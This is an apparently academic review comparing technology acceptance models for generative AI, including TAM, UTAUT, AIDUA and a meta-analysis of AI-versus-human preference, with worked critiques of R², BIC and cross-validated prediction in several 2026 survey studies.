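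Sun and Alkwaldi (2026), in *Toward a New Model of GenAI Acceptance*, propose merging TAM and UTAUT and adding perceived creativity, reliability concerns, ethical and legal risks, and trust. They describe a planned survey but report no results. Reliability concerns and trust may turn out to be the same construct, because a scale of reliability concerns could be measuring functional trust with the scoring reversed. Perceived creativity looks more distinct, although people who use a chatbot for ideas may answer questions about its creativity as if they were about its usefulness.

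### Replacing it with AIDUA

Supporters of replacement say that people judge an AI system partly as they would judge a person doing the same job, whereas TAM treats the system as a tool that its user operates. The best-known alternative is the model of artificially intelligent device use acceptance (AIDUA). Gursoy, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Consumers acceptance of artificially intelligent (AI) device use in service delivery*, developed it for service encounters, such as a hotel guest dealing with a robot. Customers go through three stages:

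1. In the primary appraisal, they form a first impression from social influence, enjoyment and anthropomorphism.
2. In the secondary appraisal, they weigh how well the device will perform against the effort of using it. This produces an emotion, positive or negative.
3. In the outcome stage, the emotion determines whether they accept the device or object to it.

Most of the constructs come from UTAUT and UTAUT2.

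| AIDUA construct | Closest older construct | New? |
|---|---|---|
| Social influence | Social influence (UTAUT) | No |
| Hedonic motivation | Enjoyment (UTAUT2) | No |
| Anthropomorphism | None | Yes |
| Performance expectancy | Usefulness | No |
| Effort expectancy | Ease of use | No |
| Emotion | Attitude | Partly |
| Willingness to use | Intention | No |
| Objection to use | None | Yes, as an outcome |

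AIDUA's main contribution is the order of its stages. Under AIDUA, social influence and enjoyment should affect acceptance only through the later stages, so neither should have a direct effect once usefulness and ease of use are in the model. In the student survey, enjoyment kept a direct effect of .25. This counts against a strict reading of AIDUA, but the survey did not measure emotion separately. Enjoying a chatbot is itself an emotion, so the first and second stages may overlap.

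Treating objection as a separate outcome is useful because an intention-to-use scale would miss it. For example, a guest may be willing to use an automated check-in desk and still object to the hotel replacing its receptionists.

AIDUA has no construct for trust of any kind, so it can't show whether trust adds anything to usefulness. Researchers have begun to extend it in turn. *Acceptance of artificial intelligence devices in banking services* added technology anxiety and risk aversion as moderators in a survey of about 575 bank customers. *Customer Acceptance of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Hospitality Services* tested AIDUA's stages on 210 guests at 14 luxury hotels in India. Studies like these can show that AIDUA's own paths hold, but testing whether it predicts customers' answers better than UTAUT requires fitting both models to the same sample.

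Effort expectancy may also be scored in opposite directions in UTAUT and AIDUA. In UTAUT, a high score means that a system seems easy to use. Gursoy and colleagues found that anthropomorphism raised effort expectancy. Researchers who borrow AIDUA's items should check whether a high score means ease or effort before comparing coefficients.

### Starting from how people judge an agent

*From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis by Li and colleagues, starts instead from comparisons between AI and humans. It includes only experiments and quasi-experiments that compared people's responses to an AI and to a human in the same role. Each of its 287 effect sizes is the difference between the two average responses in standard deviations (Cohen's d), with negative values meaning that people preferred the human. The average was −.15 (confidence interval −.22 to −.08). The middle half of the effect sizes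 ran from about −.43 to .26, so people preferred the AI in many of the comparisons.

Li and colleagues then coded nine features of the AI in each study. The table shows how much each feature shifts the effect size, with the other features, the task, the participants and the study design held constant.

| Feature of the AI | Effect sizes with the feature | Shift in d | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable than humans at the task | 21 | .475 | < .001 |
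| Costs money to use | 8 | .368 | .044 |
| General-purpose, not specialised | 37 | .278 | .007 |
| Shows which data it uses | 76 | .143 | .062 |
| Involves the user closely | 44 | .048 | .596 |
| Reliable | 78 | −.078 | .283 |
| Shows how it works | 7 | −.255 | .165 |
| Carries out the task instead of advising | 153 | −.335 | < .001 |
| Human-like | 18 | −.376 | .009 |

The paper describes the first result as a 13% increase in acceptance, which is easy to misread. The .475 converts to a 63% chance that a randomly chosen person from one group responds more favourably than a randomly chosen person from the other. That is 13 percentage points above the 50% chance expected with no effect.

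Li and colleagues expected three features to have opposite effects depending on whether people see AI as a tool or as an agent. If people see it as a tool, they should prefer AI that is general-purpose, free and requires little involvement. If they see it as an agent, they should prefer a specialist, take a price as a sign of quality and want to stay involved. People preferred general-purpose AI, which supports the tool view. They also preferred paid AI, which supports the agent view, but that result is based on eight effect sizes and was unstable in the robustness checks. Involvement made no difference. The evidence for treating AI as an agent comes mainly from people's reluctance to let it carry out tasks, which the agent view predicted.

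These features describe the system, while usefulness and trust are beliefs about it, so the two don't compete as explanations. Li and colleagues treat the features as causes of usefulness, ease of use and trustworthiness, much as Davis treated a system's design as a cause of beliefs in TAM. Capability probably works through usefulness and functional trust. The AI's role, as adviser or performer, is the best candidate for an effect that TAM leaves out. Researchers could test this by checking whether people who rate an advising and an acting version equally useful still prefer the adviser. The meta-analysis did not include beliefs as predictors, so it can't answer this question or show that its features predict better than TAM does.

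The outcome is also different, and acceptance relative to a human is weak evidence of how much people will use an AI when they have no human to turn to.

### Why a larger R² does not settle the comparison

Researchers often cite R² to support a bigger model. *Modeling generative AI adoption in higher education* combined TAM with two psychological theories and explained 83% of the variance in intention among 517 students in Jordan. That figure alone doesn't show that the combined model is better than TAM.

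Extra predictors raise R² somewhat by chance, even if they are random noise. Suppose two constructs explain 50% of the variance among 100 people, and a researcher adds eight columns of random numbers. The expected rise is:

(1 − .50) × 8 ÷ (100 − 3) = .04

The new model would seem to explain four more percentage points of variance. R² describes how well a model fits answers the researcher has already used, though it is often mistaken for a measure of prediction, according to *Predictive model selection in partial least squares path modeling*.

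Out-of-sample prediction tests a model on people it has not seen:

1. Divide the sample into ten groups.
2. Estimate the model on nine of them.
3. Use the result to predict the intentions of the people in the tenth group, and record the errors.
4. Repeat until every group has been the tenth.
5. Do the same for the rival model and compare the average squared errors.

Predictors made of random numbers tend to make these predictions worse, because their weights reflect chance patterns in the first nine groups. For the last step, *Prediction: Coveted, Yet Forsaken?* (Liengaard et al., 2021) introduced the cross-validated predictive ability test (CVPAT), which checks whether the difference in error is larger than chance would produce.

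A penalty for extra constructs is simpler because it needs no division of the sample. For a regression, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) can be calculated from R², the number of people (n) and the number of predictors (k):

BIC = n × ln(1 − R²) + k × ln(n)

Analysts prefer the model with the lower value and usually ignore differences below 2. The comparison is valid only when the models are fitted to the same people and the same outcome. The table makes this comparison for two surveys from earlier sections, using the recalculated increases in explained variance.

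| Addition to the model | People | Rise in explained variance (points) | Change in BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust added to TAM, student chatbot survey | 229 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Functional trust added to TAM, smart technologies | 640 | 3.1 | −48 |
| Relational trust added after functional trust, smart technologies | 640 | about 0 | +6 |

Trust had a statistically significant coefficient when it was the only addition to TAM in the student survey, but the BIC favours neither TAM alone nor TAM with trust. For smart technologies, the BIC clearly favours adding only functional trust.

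Neither method removes the problems of relying on a single questionnaire, because the people in the tenth group answered the same form as everyone else. Predicting recorded use some weeks later, or answers about a different product, is a harder test.

### Two comparisons from 2026

*Utilitarian vs Human-Centered AI Acceptance* (Parameswara, Berlilana and Saputro, 2026) compared TAM with a model built on transparency, ethical alignment, trust and autonomy, using responses about ChatGPT from 100 undergraduates at one Indonesian university. TAM explained 76.5% of the variance in intention, and the human-centred model explained 50.5%. The abstract gives 70.9% for the human-centred model, but the results table reports that figure for trust.

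The gap is probably too large. In the human-centred model, attitude is the only direct predictor of intention, so its R² is simply the square of their correlation (.711² = .505). The published TAM paths imply a much higher correlation between the same two constructs:

Usefulness with attitude = .513 + .439 × .655 = .80

Attitude with intention = .552 + .368 × .80 = .85

Both models use data from the same students, so the correlation between attitude and intention should be almost the same in each. Either the models used different scores for attitude or intention, or one set of figures contains an error. If .85 is right for both, the human-centred model explains about 72% of the variance in intention, and TAM's lead falls from 26 percentage points to about five.

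Several human-centred constructs also failed the test of discriminant validity. Autonomy had a reliability of .47 and an HTMT of 1.07 with intention, and the HTMT between trust and transparency was .97. Parameswara and colleagues compared the models by R², effect sizes and fit, without out-of-sample prediction or a formal test. They also did not fit a combined model, which would have shown whether trust explains anything beyond usefulness.

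*Digital Adoption of Generative AI Tools* (2026) compared TAM with an extended version, using out-of-sample prediction on data from 1,001 users in Saudi Arabia. The extended model added mental load and ratings of a tool's quality, transparency, integration with other software and reduction of unnecessary steps. Its prediction errors were significantly smaller than those of TAM alone in a cross-validated predictive ability test (CVPAT).

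The wording of the items suggests that part of the gain came from measuring the old constructs more thoroughly. One mental-load item, "Using GenAI requires high mental effort", is the reverse of an ease-of-use item, "Interacting with GenAI does not require a lot of mental effort". The quality item is about accurate and reliable outputs, so it measures functional or epistemic trust. The item on unnecessary steps is close to usefulness. Each of the four ratings has a single item, so nobody can estimate its measurement error.

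The gains from individual additions may also be small. The study's f² for integration as a moderator implies that it adds .038 × (1 − .642), or about 1.4 percentage points, to the explained variance in use. With 1,001 people, a gain that small can easily be statistically significant. The study measured use with one agreement item about using generative AI frequently, so the larger model predicted self-reported use.

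### Which model for which question

The table suggests a starting point for four common questions. Its rows differ most in the last column because the trust measure should depend on the behaviour being studied.

| Question | Model | Trust measure | Behaviour to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will employees adopt the tool? | UTAUT, including voluntariness | Functional | Logged use, including people who never start |
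| Do people depend on its factual answers? | TAM | Epistemic, with functional trust as a control | Whether they follow correct and incorrect answers |
| Do people turn to it for emotional companionship? | UTAUT2, with usefulness items about comfort | Relational, with functional trust as a control | Time spent and personal matters disclosed |
| Will people delegate tasks to an agent? | TAM, with the agent's role varied by experiment | Functional, with items on staying within instructions | Permissions granted and how often people step in |

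A survey of workplace adoption should go to everyone with access to the tool. Non-users can answer questions about what they expect, as participants did when Davis showed them a prototype on videotape. Anxiety and self-efficacy should be included only if the analysis keeps ease of use in the model and checks what they add to it. A study of continued use should also include habit from UTAUT2.

Studies of how people depend on factual answers from generative AI need the shortest acceptance model, because frequent use is a poor sign that people believe the answers. *Comparing Student Acceptance of ChatGPT and Claude AI* reports a 2026 finding by Cabrera and Neville that students in the United Kingdom kept using generative AI while openly distrusting its results. In these studies, usefulness and ease of use are included mainly to check that the measure of epistemic trust does not simply reflect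 general approval.

Companionship is the question with the least evidence behind any model. AIDUA describes customers dealing with a device that does a service worker's job, so it may not fit companionship even though it includes emotion and anthropomorphism. Li and colleagues found a penalty for human-likeness, but it comes from 18 effect sizes in which people compared an AI with a human, and someone who seeks out an AI companion may want that likeness. Recorded behaviour matters more here than in a study of office software, because relational trust is hard to separate from the comfort people come for.

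The reluctance to let AI act is the best clue about delegation, but only seven of the 287 effect sizes came from real-world settings. A researcher could give people one of two versions of the same agent, one that proposes each step and waits for approval and one that carries out the steps itself, with identical results. Participants would rate usefulness and functional trust, then decide which of their accounts or files the agent may use for the next task. The task should be the same in both versions, because Li and colleagues found lower acceptance where tasks involved moral judgement or private data. If people grant fewer permissions to the version that acts without approval, even when they rate it equally useful and trustworthy, then control over the task belongs in the model as a separate construct.
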